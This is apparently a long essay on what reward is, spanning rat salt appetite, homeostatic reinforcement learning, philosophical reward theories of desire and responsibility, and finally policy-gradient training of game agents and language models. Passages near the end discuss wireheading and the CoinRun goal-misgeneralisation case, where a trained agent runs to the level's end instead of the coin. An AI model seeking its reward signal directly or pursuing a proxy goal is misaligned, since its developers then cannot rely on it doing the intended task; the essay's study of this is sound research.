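After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its taste, the researchers injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together mimic a severe shortage of sodium, a condition the rats had never experienced. The next day the levers appeared without salt or sugar. The rats approached the salt lever the first time they saw it, sniffed and nibbled it within seconds, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before, so the shortage had not made them keener on levers in general. They did not taste the salt again until later that day, when they responded with the tongue movements that rats make to pleasant tastes. A few days after their sodium had returned to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong salt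 solution since the test.

### Why past experience gives the wrong answer

A simple RL model keeps a running value for the lever and moves it part of the way towards each new reward:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

If the taste of strong salt counts as a reward of −1, the lever's value falls from 0 to about −0.99 over 50 pairings, so the rat avoids the lever. The value is still about −0.99 when the lever first appears in the test. Each appearance without salt brings a reward of 0, which raises the value to about −0.90 after one appearance and about −0.35 after ten. A rat could learn this way that the lever is harmless, but the value would never become positive.

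Enlarging the state solved the problem in the button task, but it does not help here by itself. If the state includes the rat's sodium level, then seeing the salt lever while short of sodium is a new state, and the rat has no stored value for it. The rat should ignore the lever or, if it generalises from similar states, avoid it. Even a rat that plans ahead and correctly expects salt would avoid the lever if it judged salt by how good it had been in the past.

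Robinson and Berridge conclude that the lever triggers a memory of the taste itself, and that the brain recalculates how attractive this taste is given the body's current state. They use the model in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009), which adds log κ to the learned value. The factor κ is 1 in the condition in which the rat learned, and it grows with the appetite for salt. If the learned value is −1 and κ rises to 20, the lever's value becomes about −1 + 3 = 2. The formula therefore allows the reversal, but it does not determine how large κ should be for a given shortage. κ must also apply only to the salt lever, because the sugar lever did not become more attractive.

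Rats do not always revalue salt this quickly. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier experiments in which rats newly short of sodium did not perform actions that would have brought them salt until they had tasted it in that state. If a single reward function, recalculated from bodily need, controlled everything a rat did, both kinds of behaviour should have changed at once.

### Reward as a fall in drive

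A theory that starts from the body can say how much the reward should change. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give each regulated variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, a *setpoint*, the level at which the body holds it. *Drive* measures the body's distance from its setpoints. The reward of an outcome is the amount by which it lowers drive:

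reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose drive is the square of the distance from a single setpoint for food, and an animal eats 2 units.

| Condition before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units short | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 units short | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Sated | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same food is worth three times as much to the hungrier animal, and it punishes the sated one because it pushes the body past its setpoint. With the same figures for sodium, the salt is worth −4 to a rat in balance and 12 to a rat that is 4 units short. The value can change before the rat tastes salt again, if the rat expects salt after the lever and calculates the reward from its present sodium level. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their model that does this by learning what outcome to expect from each action. A version that only stored the values of actions would fail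 for the same reason as the simple RL model.

To calculate drive from several needs, they raise each distance to a power n, add the results, and take the m-th root of the total. With n = 4 and m = 2, a single need gives the squared distance again, so food is still worth 12 to an animal that is 4 units short. If the animal is also 4 units short of water, drive starts at √(4⁴ + 4⁴), or about 22.6, and falls to √(2⁴ + 4⁴), or about 16.5, when it eats, so the food is now worth only about 6. This fits evidence that one strong need can suppress interest in satisfying another.

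### What the stability proof assumes

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its setpoints, in a particular sense. If γ is the discount factor, then

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

where the last term adds up the drive after each step. The starting drive is fixed, so making the left side larger means making the total discounted drive smaller.

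Suppose an animal is 4 units short and eats 2 units at each of two meals, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its rewards are 12 and 4, so their discounted total is 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6. The drive is 4 after the first meal and 0 after the second, so the formula also gives 16 − 0.1 × 4 = 15.6. If the animal waits one step before eating, the total falls to about 14.0, because it spends longer in need. Without discounting, the total is 16 whether or not the animal waits. It is also 16 for an animal that first starves itself almost to death and then recovers, because the gains during recovery cancel the earlier losses. Keramati and Gutkin therefore offer stability as a reason why animals discount the future.

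Their proof compares only paths that end at the setpoint. It requires a discount factor below 1 and an animal that estimates correctly, on average, what each outcome will do to its body. Discounted stability also differs from survival, because with a discount factor of 0.9, a drive of 100 fifty steps ahead counts for only about 0.5 now, less than a present shortfall of one unit. The result follows by algebra from the definition of reward, so we need evidence from animals to show that any of them has such a reward.

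In some of this evidence, rats prepare for a need that has not yet arisen. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, rats received alcohol each day after a distinctive signal, and over eight days their temperature dropped less and less. When the signal came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, as they had learned to warm up in advance. In the model, warming up is worthwhile because it prevents a larger deviation later. Keramati and Gutkin argue that a factor like κ can't explain this, because the rats' temperature is still normal when the signal arrives, so they have no present need that could boost the signal's value.

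### The reward or the body's regulation

Keramati and Gutkin want to avoid the circularity of saying that animals seek reward while defining reward as whatever animals seek. They start from physiological stability because it is observable. They prove that maximising reward is equivalent to maintaining stability, but the equivalence holds in both directions, so it doesn't make stability more basic than reward. The better argument is that we can define drive from measurements of the body, without mentioning what the animal pursues, and then calculate reward from drive.

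But an animal can find something rewarding that does nothing for its body, and can fail to find something rewarding that meets a bodily need. Animals will work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered it directly to their stomachs, although water relieved their thirst by either route. Keramati and Gutkin explain both findings by supposing that animals estimate from taste how much an outcome will reduce drive, and that this estimate, which can be wrong, is the reward that shapes their behaviour.

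Researchers can also create the signal of a bodily need in an animal that doesn't have the need. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) trained mice to respond to one tone for food and another for water. They then artificially activated hunger-promoting neurons in mice that had eaten their fill. The average response of individual dopamine neurons to the food tone rose to about two and a half times its previous level, but their response to the water tone did not rise. Real hunger had a similar but weaker effect. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) report in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* that the same type of neuron is necessary for hunger to amplify the dopamine response to food, and that its activity suppresses the response to other rewards.

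So regulation and reward seem to explain different things about the agent. The body's need for sodium explains why it is useful for salt to become attractive, and sets a standard by which the animal can go wrong, as it does with saccharin. A signal in the brain moves the animal to act, and that signal normally follows the need but can operate without it. These experiments leave open whether the animal is seeking salt, a fall in drive or something else. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge rival theories of regulation in which deviations from setpoints control behaviour directly and reward is redundant.

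### Setpoints that could be wrong

Like a curiosity bonus, a drive term is added by a modeller to explain behaviour that the stated reward did not predict. We chose the weight on the monkey's puzzle by watching how long the monkey played, but for sodium we can also test the blood. *Gut Microbiota as a Mediator of Dietary Salt Effects on Blood Pressure* gives the range in healthy adults as 135 to 145 millimoles per litre, with harmful effects above and below it. Explaining a rat's craving by a sodium shortage is therefore wrong if the rat has plenty of sodium and no signal of shortage.

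The theory also predicts that eating more than the body needs reduces the reward. In our example, 2 units of food are worth 4 to an animal that is 2 units short, but 4 units are worth 0 and 5 units are worth −5. A simpler model that multiplies the need by the amount of food predicts that more is always better.

In *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system* (Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025), the same mice were short of water at some times and short of salt at others. When they were thirsty, water raised the activity of their dopamine neurons, while strong salt water raised it briefly and then lowered it below its usual level. When they were short of salt, salt water raised the activity and plain water lowered it. A model with setpoints for water and sodium reproduced the overall pattern, though not the exact sizes of the responses.

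Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, came closer to testing the setpoint itself. They infused weak or strong salt solution into the mouths of rats short of sodium. In the rats that reached satiation, the dopamine response dropped sharply just before the appetite for salt faded. Both changes happened only after a rat had received enough sodium to replace what such rats typically lose. That amount measures need independently of how much the rats wanted the salt.

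In practice, researchers don't always use such measures. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) based the setpoint on behaviour, choosing it and other parameters to match rats' preference for sodium over potassium. They then tested the model against dopamine measurements they hadn't used in the fitting, and it matched them, including a weaker response to the last five infusions of salt than to the first five.

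*Taste salience and increased NaCl ingestion* (2006) reports that rats drank more salt with each new depletion, which is also hard to explain with a fixed setpoint. If each depletion causes the same shortage, the rats should drink the same amount each time. We could raise the setpoint after every depletion, but if we chose the increase to fit the amount they drank, we would again be redescribing their behaviour.

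Keramati and Gutkin face this problem with overeating. To explain why animals eat very tasty food when sated, they add a term T to the reward. In our example, eating 2 units when sated is worth −4 + T, so an animal with T = 5 gets a reward of 1 and keeps eating. They show that adding T is mathematically equivalent to raising the setpoint, here by 1.25 units, or to having the animal overestimate its hunger by the same amount. We can't tell from behaviour towards this food which of the three explanations is right. Measuring the setpoint independently could rule out one of them, whereas T by itself is as easy to adjust as a curiosity bonus.

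The theory does not replace the curiosity bonus. Keramati and Gutkin say it applies only to rewards with a corresponding regulatory system, and that extending it to novelty and social rewards remains a challenge. To explain why Harlow's monkeys worked on puzzles, the theory would need a bodily setpoint for puzzle-solving, and nobody has found one.

### From hunger to a career in law

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, extend setpoints to goals that no bodily need prescribes. They start from what they call the reward paradox. A video game awards points, but an animal in nature gets only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out their value itself. They regard curiosity bonuses as a partial answer at best, because in most artificial systems these supplement an external reward and leave its origin unexplained.

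They propose that people also have setpoints for things like financial stability, moral worth and professional status, and that reward is progress towards them. Their example is a student choosing a career. On the standard account, she would have to compare an enormous number of possible futures and pick the most rewarding. On theirs, she first decides to become a lawyer and then does whatever brings her closer to that goal, such as studying for her exams instead of seeing friends.

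Some of Juechems and Summerfield's evidence suggests that people aim for a certain level and then stop. One study they cite found that New York taxi drivers tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. Someone maximising income would do better to work longer on good days. Their own experiment is weaker evidence. People stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid for whichever animal they had fewer of, so 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. They tended to choose the animal they were short of, but so would anyone who only wanted the money. Juechems and Summerfield accept that paying for both animals in one currency limits what the study can show.

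A larger difficulty for Juechems and Summerfield is explaining where the setpoints come from. They assume that the setpoints for hunger and thirst are innate, which, as Hamidi and Deacon point out, leaves evolution to explain them. *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis* describes a possible middle case, a setpoint for social contact that shifts with an animal's experience. A setpoint for being a lawyer, however, is not innate. If the student chose law because it would be rewarding, and reward is progress towards her goal, the explanation is circular, as Juechems and Summerfield recognise. They suggest that some goals are means to simpler ones and that others come from friends or advertising, but they admit that they "do not know how goals are computed".

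Without an answer, a career setpoint is in some ways easier to adjust to fit behaviour than a curiosity bonus, which at least has a formula. If the student studies hard, we can say she is approaching her setpoint, and if she drops out to paint, we can say it has moved. We could ask about her plans beforehand and check whether she stops studying once she has a guaranteed place at law school. That would be evidence that she has the goal, but we have no equivalent of a blood test to show that she needs to be a lawyer when she doesn't want to be one.

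## Human desire and what reward would be in a person

Evidence from the brain might help show what the student who hopes to be a lawyer really wants. Several philosophers and psychologists now offer RL as a theory of the human mind, relying heavily on a match between one learning algorithm and the activity of dopamine neurons. For them, reward is part of a mechanism, not just a summary of what people do. They therefore need to explain what reward is in a person, since no engineer supplies it.

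### Learning from the next prediction

The simple RL model that failed with the salt-starved rats corrects its estimate only after a reward arrives. *Temporal-difference learning* can correct an estimate sooner, by comparing it with the next estimate. Haas borrows an example from Sutton in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers. On Monday a weather forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday lowers it to 60%. The forecaster can learn from this change without waiting for Saturday. If each correction covers a tenth of the gap, the forecaster will give 87% on the next Monday with similar conditions.

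For reward, the learner corrects the old value by a fraction of the error, as in the simple model, but the error is now

error = reward + γ × value of the next situation − value of the present situation

where γ is the discount factor. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese, which has a reward of 1. At first the sound has a value of 0, and nothing of value follows the cheese, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If each correction covers a tenth of the error, the sound's value rises to 0.1. After many repetitions it is close to 1, and the cheese no longer produces an error. If a light then starts to come on before the sound, the error when the sound begins is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The light gains value even though cheese never follows it directly.

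In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys behaves much like this error. The neurons fired when a monkey unexpectedly received juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, they fired at the light instead of the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, they fired less than usual at the moment it was due. Haas considers this match arguably the most significant connection between RL and the brain.

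The match between the dopamine signal and the prediction error in temporal-difference learning is good evidence that animals learn in something like this way. But the error is different from the reward. An animal that eats a fully expected meal receives a reward and almost no error, and it still eats. So the dopamine signal may drive learning without being what the animal seeks.

### Desire as what teaches us

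Philosophers most often explain desire in terms of action. On a common version, wanting tea means being disposed to do whatever you believe will get you tea. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, recalls Warren Quinn's objection to this view. Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He is disposed to turn radios on, but he doesn't seem to want them on.

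The philosopher Timothy Schroeder looked for what in the brain causes the actions, feelings and thoughts that we associate with desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains that he and Carolyn Morillo both identified it as the dopamine-releasing reward system but disagreed about what that system does. Morillo thought its activity was pleasure, while Schroeder thought it produced a kind of unconscious learning and that pleasure was one of the system's effects. Experiments in which rats without a working reward system still seemed to enjoy tastes are evidence against Morillo's view.

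Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly then developed the *reward theory of desire*. It holds that you want something for its own sake if your reward system treats it as a reward, that is, if getting it drives this kind of learning. They give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If the smile makes his brain release a positive learning signal, he wanted the smile or something it stands for, such as her approval. Juan has this desire even when asleep, because the desire is the way his reward system is organised. Pober compares it to the connection between a light bulb and its switch, which remains when the light is off.

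The theory depends on connecting two senses of "reward". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Three Faces of Desire* sets out Schroeder's reasoning that to be rewarded, in the ordinary sense, is to be given something you desire, so if RL describes the same kind of reward, it also explains what desire is. But the two senses might refer to different things, as they seem to in a creature that can represent the weather and learn from it but can't move or feel. On the reward theory, it could want sunny days without being glad of them or doing anything to bring them about. The Encyclopedia notes that many will find this hard to accept, and that defenders have to treat desire as a natural kind with a hidden nature that may be present without its familiar signs.

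The theory does have an advantage when those signs vary. A parent may do less for a child when sleepy than when wide awake, but we wouldn't say the sleepy parent wants the child's welfare any less. If the strength of a desire depends on how strongly the desire drives learning, that strength can stay the same while the desire's effects on action change.

This theory defines desire using the training reading of reward, so an agent wants an outcome only if reaching it can train the agent. The corridor robot still rolls to the charger after the engineer cuts its reward wire, but reaching the charger can no longer teach it anything. If it ever wanted to get there, it no longer does, and like the man with the radios, it now acts without a desire to.

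Pober accepts the link between desire and the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder tie desire to the wrong part of that system. The system compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected. For Arpaly and Schroeder, we desire what the system treats as a reward when we get it, whereas for Pober we desire what the system expects to be rewarding. He imagines Marge, who is disgusted by the thought of frog legs but tries them out of politeness and loves them. The original theory seems to imply that she wanted frog legs all along, while Pober's implies that she starts to want them after tasting them.

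The choice matters for addiction. Suppose a drug brings a reward of 3 but the addict's reward system keeps predicting 8. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that we are responsible for what we do because it comes from our intrinsic desires. They think addiction can reduce responsibility because the behaviour is driven by the mistaken prediction of 8, which is not a desire. If desire is the prediction, as Pober argues, their argument fails because the behaviour does come from a desire.

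### A mind that evaluates

In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) argues more broadly that the mind continually and automatically rates things as better or worse, and that these ratings guide what we perceive, remember and do.

Haas defends her weaker thesis, that this *valuation* is found throughout the mind alongside other kinds of thinking. Some of her evidence comes from binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the viewer's experience switches between them. People tend to see a picture more if they associate it with reward, and less if they associate it with punishment. Haas argues that theories on which perception is mainly prediction give us no reason to expect this. She also notes that people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the reward system, have trouble remembering to carry out their intentions. This is weaker evidence, because the disease impairs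 much else besides valuation.

Haas does not accept the stronger thesis. If it means that valuation guides every selection the mind makes, a single counterexample would refute it, and she thinks an evolved mind probably contains one. If it means that all thinking depends on valuation, she considers it unfalsifiable, because any behaviour or thought could be described as maximising reward. The pacing robot raised the same problem, and Haas avoids it by making a claim that enough counterexamples could refute.

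Haas's weaker thesis is a partial account of what motivates an agent, not a claim that people ultimately want reward. She also leaves open how the brain turns sensations into rewards.

### Cheese, grapes and responsibility

The philosopher Chandra Sripada defends *valuationism*, the view that simple representations of expected value steer human behaviour, including deliberation and self-control. His *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* (2026) answers critics who say that some processes leading to action bypass value, and that different psychological systems do not share a currency. Hayden and Niv go further than these critics by considering the possibility that the brain contains no common-currency value at all, though they accept that the activity of many neurons varies with the value that researchers estimate in particular tasks.

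Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* (2026), asks what would follow if we were RL agents. He calls RL a "foundationalist" conception of agency because everything the agent learns to value rests on a reward function that a designer or biology supplied in advance. For Sripada, this function determines what the agent seeks for its own sake.

Suppose an agent's reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The agent may end up with grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which path leads to the cheese. But if it has accurate values and makes no mistakes, it will always choose the cheese. By the same reasoning, an agent whose reward function favours harming people over helping them cannot knowingly and competently choose to help. Learning cannot change this, because it improves the agent's values and policy as measured by the reward function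 but leaves the reward function itself unchanged. Sripada concludes that the agent is not truly morally responsible for the harm it does.

Sripada thinks this argument avoids some disputed premises of older arguments against responsibility. It does not rely on the claim that the past and the laws of nature determine everything we do, or on Galen Strawson's premise that to be responsible for an action we must be responsible for the desires behind it. Sripada treats it as an open empirical question whether human beings are RL agents.

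He considers several changes that might make the agent responsible for what it does. Giving it a larger world with more choices leaves the reward function as it was. Making it choose at random one time in ten would sometimes produce grapes, but only by making it less predictable. A higher-order reward function could select among lower ones, but the agent could not revise the higher-order function. The agent could also be rewarded for doing whatever morality requires and left to work out what that is. Such an agent might reason its way out of a habit of deceiving people, but the same moral reasoning would not persuade an agent that started with a reward for doing whatever its selfish interests require.

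One proposal compares reward with the starting beliefs of someone who reasons by Bayes's rule. Suppose one person begins 90% confident of a hypothesis and another 10% confident. If both see evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if the hypothesis is true, both end up more than 99% confident. Agents with different reward functions might likewise converge on the right aims. Sripada replies that starting beliefs correspond instead to an agent's starting values, which learning corrects, and that the reward function corresponds to the rule that scores beliefs for accuracy. Evidence about the weather, for example, never leads anyone to change that rule.

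This reply succeeds against the analogy, but the inference that an agent's aims cannot change because this learning process cannot revise the reward function is more doubtful. Sripada's own example is a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team, and nobody is born wanting the Lions to win. In his account, the team becomes rewarding because watching it involves athletic displays and the company of a father and friends, which are innately attractive. He uses "prespecified reward function" as shorthand for this innate basis and the way it directs our attachments. The fixed part is therefore much less specific than a preference for cheese over grapes. The same child might have grown up to love another team, and the things we want for their own sake can change with experience.

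Sripada could answer that the fan did not choose this attachment by reasoning about what was worth wanting. That may be true, but the objection would then be that we do not control where our aims come from. This is close to Strawson's argument, which Sripada did not want to rely on.

Our aims might also change because we come to see a situation differently. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* argues that an agent's values lie partly in how it divides up the possibilities. Someone who enjoys winning arguments may learn to distinguish persuading a friend from humiliating one, and may then want only to persuade. Sripada can say that the underlying reward function had favoured persuasion from the start. But unless we knew that function before the person changed, this would be another reward fitted after the fact.

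Even if the reward function never changes, the agent may still be to blame. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, an agent that harms people knowingly and competently, because that is what it most basically wants, would clearly be responsible. Sripada's argument needs the further premise that a responsible agent must be able to choose knowingly and competently against its most basic aims.

His claim about what the agent can choose also depends on the motivational reading. If reward only helped the agent learn, a fully informed agent could act against it without making a mistake.

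### A teaching signal and an ultimate aim

De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that reward in a person would have to meet two requirements that seem incompatible. It should be a simple signal that the body can produce from birth, so that we can learn from it, and it should be something that could matter to a person for its own sake, so that it can be what we ultimately want. He calls this the *puzzle of reward*.

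One answer is that reward consists of innate signals from things like food, sex and bodily harm. This fits reward's role as a teaching signal very well. But if those signals are also our ultimate aim, then people pursue science and love only as a means to them. The same objection has long been made to the view that people want only pleasure. It would also follow that the best life is one spent pressing a button that produces the signals directly, which RL researchers call *wireheading*. We usually regard such behaviour as a problem, as with compulsive scrolling through bad news, and can sometimes resist it when we think about it.

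Another answer is that reward is progress towards goals we have acquired, such as our children's happiness or proving a theorem. The setpoint theory of careers is one such view. This answer attributes more believable aims to people, but de Font-Reaulx thinks it also cannot explain where the goals come from, since learning a goal already requires a standard of success. Proving a theorem also plays a very different role in the mind from the taste of sugar, so it is a poor candidate for a simple teaching signal.

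His own view, *evidentialism*, assigns the two jobs to different things. Reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity he calls *basic value*, which is what the mind tries to obtain. He compares this with seeing how far away a tree is. The pattern of light on the retina changes our estimate of the distance, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina.

Suppose you think an unfamiliar food is equally likely to have high or low basic value, and that a pleasant taste is four times as likely if the value is high. After a pleasant taste, the chance that the value is high rises from 50% to 80%. Other evidence can change the estimate without any new signal. In one of de Font-Reaulx's examples, someone who wants a doughnut reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less.

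This changes what a rational agent should do about wireheading. Suppose you know that a button produces the pleasant taste whatever is in your mouth. The taste is then equally likely whether the food has high or low basic value, so it gives you no evidence of the food's value, and your estimate stays at 50%. An agent that pursued the signal itself would have good reason to press the button, while one that pursued basic value would only be misleading itself. Evidentialism could also explain why the generous woman might refuse the pill that gave her only the warm feeling. She can treat the feeling as a sign that helping is worthwhile, but it wouldn't be a sign of that if the pill produced it.

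The protection depends on the agent knowing where the signal comes from and using that knowledge. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary temporal-difference learning can also find basic value, provided that the signals are right on average. But that algorithm treats all signals alike, so the button would still raise its estimates. He gives another case of failure, where the basic value is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. Optical illusions suggest that people may have the same difficulty. Two lines can still look unequal after we have measured them, and an addict may still crave a drug while knowing exactly why it feels good.

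Ordinary RL agents also have some protection, for a different reason. *Reward Function Design* points out that in a common type of RL system, plans generally depend on learned values and not on the reward function itself. Such an agent may give the button no value if it has never pressed it. This protection depends on ignorance and could end with one press, whereas an evidentialist agent could know all about the button and still not press it.

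De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role, as the quantity that regulates motivation, and denies that this commits him to objective facts about value. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We can explain what Kurt does even if nothing is holy. But the proof that learning finds basic value assumes that there is a correct answer. If nothing makes one estimate of holiness better than another, Kurt can still discount signals he believes are fake, but his estimates have nothing to converge on.

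Evidentialism also revives the Bayesian analogy that Sripada rejected, because it makes reward signals a kind of evidence. If their signals were accurate enough, people who start with different aims could converge, and someone who began with a mistaken view of what matters could correct it. But this would not help someone whose signals consistently made cruelty seem valuable, so Sripada could raise his objection again about the signals.

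### Following anticipated feeling

The psychologist Amitai Shenhav thinks that feeling is the only kind of value that drives what we do, apart from habits. In Shenhav's *The affective gradient hypothesis*, "affect" includes mild feelings as well as strong emotions, such as the slight pleasantness of lunch or the brief worry that you have left your coffee at home. On this view, every situation we imagine brings some feeling, and we act to approach situations that would feel better and avoid those that would feel worse.

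Suppose another hour of work on a grant application raises your chance of meeting the deadline by 10 percentage points. Meeting it would feel like +4 and missing it like −6, so the hour is worth 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1. Opening an email to satisfy your curiosity is worth 0.5, so you keep writing. Then your phone buzzes, the email becomes more vivid, and its value triples to 1.5, so you open it.

You changed what you were doing without first choosing a new goal. Shenhav regards explaining such changes as the main advantage of his hypothesis. Psychologists can explain how people pursue a goal set by an experimenter, but have much less to say about how people choose between writing, eating and answering the phone. On his account, goals are patterns in behaviour that arise as people respond to anticipated feelings. If he is right, the planning that RL describes does not need to start from a goal.

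At a talk in March, the philosopher Rosa Cao asked Amitai Shenhav whether someone who favours RL could say that the goal is to maximise affect (Hadi, 2026, *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)*). Shenhav agreed that in one sense they could. But he said that standard RL assumes fixed goals and requires an agent to know in advance the value of every action it might take, which he called a problem of omniscience. His account needs only the few outcomes a person has in mind. Cao asked whether it had a similar problem with outcomes, and he replied that people work with whatever perception makes available.

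Shenhav's answer identifies a difference in how the agent calculates, not in what it pursues. Replacing "feeling" with "reward" throughout the grant example would leave the arithmetic unchanged. RL also includes methods that look only a few steps ahead, and Shenhav compares his proposal to such a method, used in self-driving cars. As an account of what moves an agent, his proposal is therefore close to the motivational reading, with anticipated feeling as the reward.

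Treating reward as expected feeling improves on inferring it only from choices, because researchers can ask people how they expect to feel, or measure their bodily responses, before they act. In one study from Shenhav's laboratory, people listed their goals for the coming day and rated how good or bad the outcomes would be if they did or did not complete each one. Ratings of how bad it would be not to complete a goal predicted which goals people pursued better than ratings of how good it would be to complete it. The ratings of good outcomes could have been the better predictor, so the result is evidence about motivation.

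Without such measurements, the hypothesis can become as empty as the egoist's appeal to a warm feeling, because we can always suppose that some other feeling was more vivid. The generous woman's pill also raises the question of whether her predicted or her present feeling moves her. She would feel fine after taking it, so her predicted feeling gives her no reason to refuse. The thought of leaving the stranger without money may feel bad now, and that could explain a refusal. But then she is responding to how she feels about an outcome, not to how she would feel in it. If we seek good feelings, as the theory says, her predicted feeling has to be the one that moves her. If her present feeling moves her instead, it may be moving her towards something other than feeling good.

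### Habits that ignore the result

Most of these views assume that people learn from reward in roughly the way RL describes. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, tested this on seven datasets from 594 people, including children and patients with schizophrenia. In six of the datasets, participants saw between two and six pictures in each block and had to learn which of three keys was correct for each picture. After every press, they found out whether they were right. With two pictures, people could mostly rely on *working memory*, the small amount of information we can keep in mind for a short time, but with six they had to rely more on a slower learning process.

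To find out what this slower process was, Collins looked at people's mistakes. Suppose key 2 is correct for a picture of a tiger, and someone has wrongly pressed key 1 twice and never tried key 3. Suppose also that every key starts with a value of 0.33, and that each result moves the pressed key's value a tenth of the way towards 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect". After two errors, key 1 has fallen to 0.27, while key 3 is still at 0.33. If an RL learner makes another mistake, it should therefore be more likely to press key 3 than key 1.

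People avoided their earlier errors when there were few pictures, but this tendency disappeared with six pictures in four of the five data sets that used that many. In two of the data sets, late errors in the larger blocks were more often ones the person had already made. Extra randomness could not explain the pattern, because enough of it to produce these errors would have made people much worse at the task overall.

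The best-fitting model combined working memory with a habit process that strengthens whatever response a person makes, correct or not. In the tiger example, two wrong presses of key 1 raise its strength from 0.33 to 0.46, so the person becomes more likely to press it again. Collins found the same combination in the seventh data set, where 34 people had more reason to average results over time because their feedback was sometimes misleading.

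The habit process cannot learn a good policy by itself. In simulations with two options, it performed at chance however often the better option was rewarded. When working memory controlled some of the choices, it steered the learner towards the better option, and the habit process then strengthened that response because the learner made it more often. The resulting policy looked much like an RL learner's.

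Collins leaves open the possibility that people sometimes learn values from reward. A model with working memory, habit and RL could also reproduce the pattern of errors, though it fitted less well overall. Other tasks might reveal a larger role for RL, and some studies that test people later, when working memory can no longer help, have found choices in line with standard RL. The monkeys' dopamine responses still need an explanation. Her evidence counts mainly against the assumption that a slow value-learning process produced the behaviour in tasks like these.

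That still matters for theories of desire. Feedback clearly influenced her participants' choices through working memory, so they may well have wanted to be right. But the habit process would have strengthened a wrong answer as readily as a correct one. An observer who saw only the final choices could describe the whole person as maximising reward, but would be wrong to conclude that every process behind those choices was pursuing it.

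## Game players and language models trained by reward

Researchers can look up how reward changes a machine's behaviour because an engineer wrote the rule, whereas they can only infer what reward does inside a person. Many game-playing programs and language models learn by a *policy gradient* method, which adjusts the policy directly so that actions followed by reward become more likely.

### One step of training

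Suppose the corridor robot stands next to its charger and has one adjustable number, a preference score s for going right rather than left. The probability that it goes right is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

With s at 0, p is 0.5. The robot happens to go right, and the reward is 1. The training program then raises s by

step size × reward × (1 − p).

With a step size of 1, the first success raises s from 0 to 0.5 and p to 0.62. A second success raises p to about 0.71, but adds only 0.38 to s because the robot was already more likely to go right. A reward of 0 would have left both s and p unchanged.

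The reward appears in the formula for changing s but not in the formula for choosing a move. The robot therefore doesn't need a sensor to detect reward or a forecast of it. The program could store the day's results and make all its updates at night, while the robot is off.

A single update doesn't establish which move is better. If going left also brought a reward of 1, a robot that happened to go left would become more likely to go left again. The updates favour the move with the larger reward only over many attempts.

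Developers first train language models to predict text in a large body of writing, a stage called *pretraining*, and then train them further with reward. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, describes experiments in which weak or even random rewards considerably improved mathematical reasoning. According to the experimenters, training brought out ways of reasoning the models already had, such as working through a problem in code. A random reward doesn't represent any goal, so models trained on one can't have improved by pursuing what it stood for.

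### The coin at the end of the level

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an experiment with a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran to the end of the level instead of going for the coin. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite this as a famous case of a system producing the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

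A small calculation shows how training can have this effect. Suppose the agent's score for going right is the sum of two cues, each multiplied by a weight that starts at 0. The coin cue is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The cue for the end of the level is always 2, because the end is always to the right and is easy to detect. After one reward for going right to the coin, each weight rises by 0.5 times its cue, to 0.5 for the coin and 1 for the end. If the coin is now on the left, the score is 0.5 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 1.5, and the agent goes right 82% of the time. The engineer meant to reward the agent for reaching the coin, but the reward raised both weights, and it raised the weight for the end of the level more because that cue was larger.

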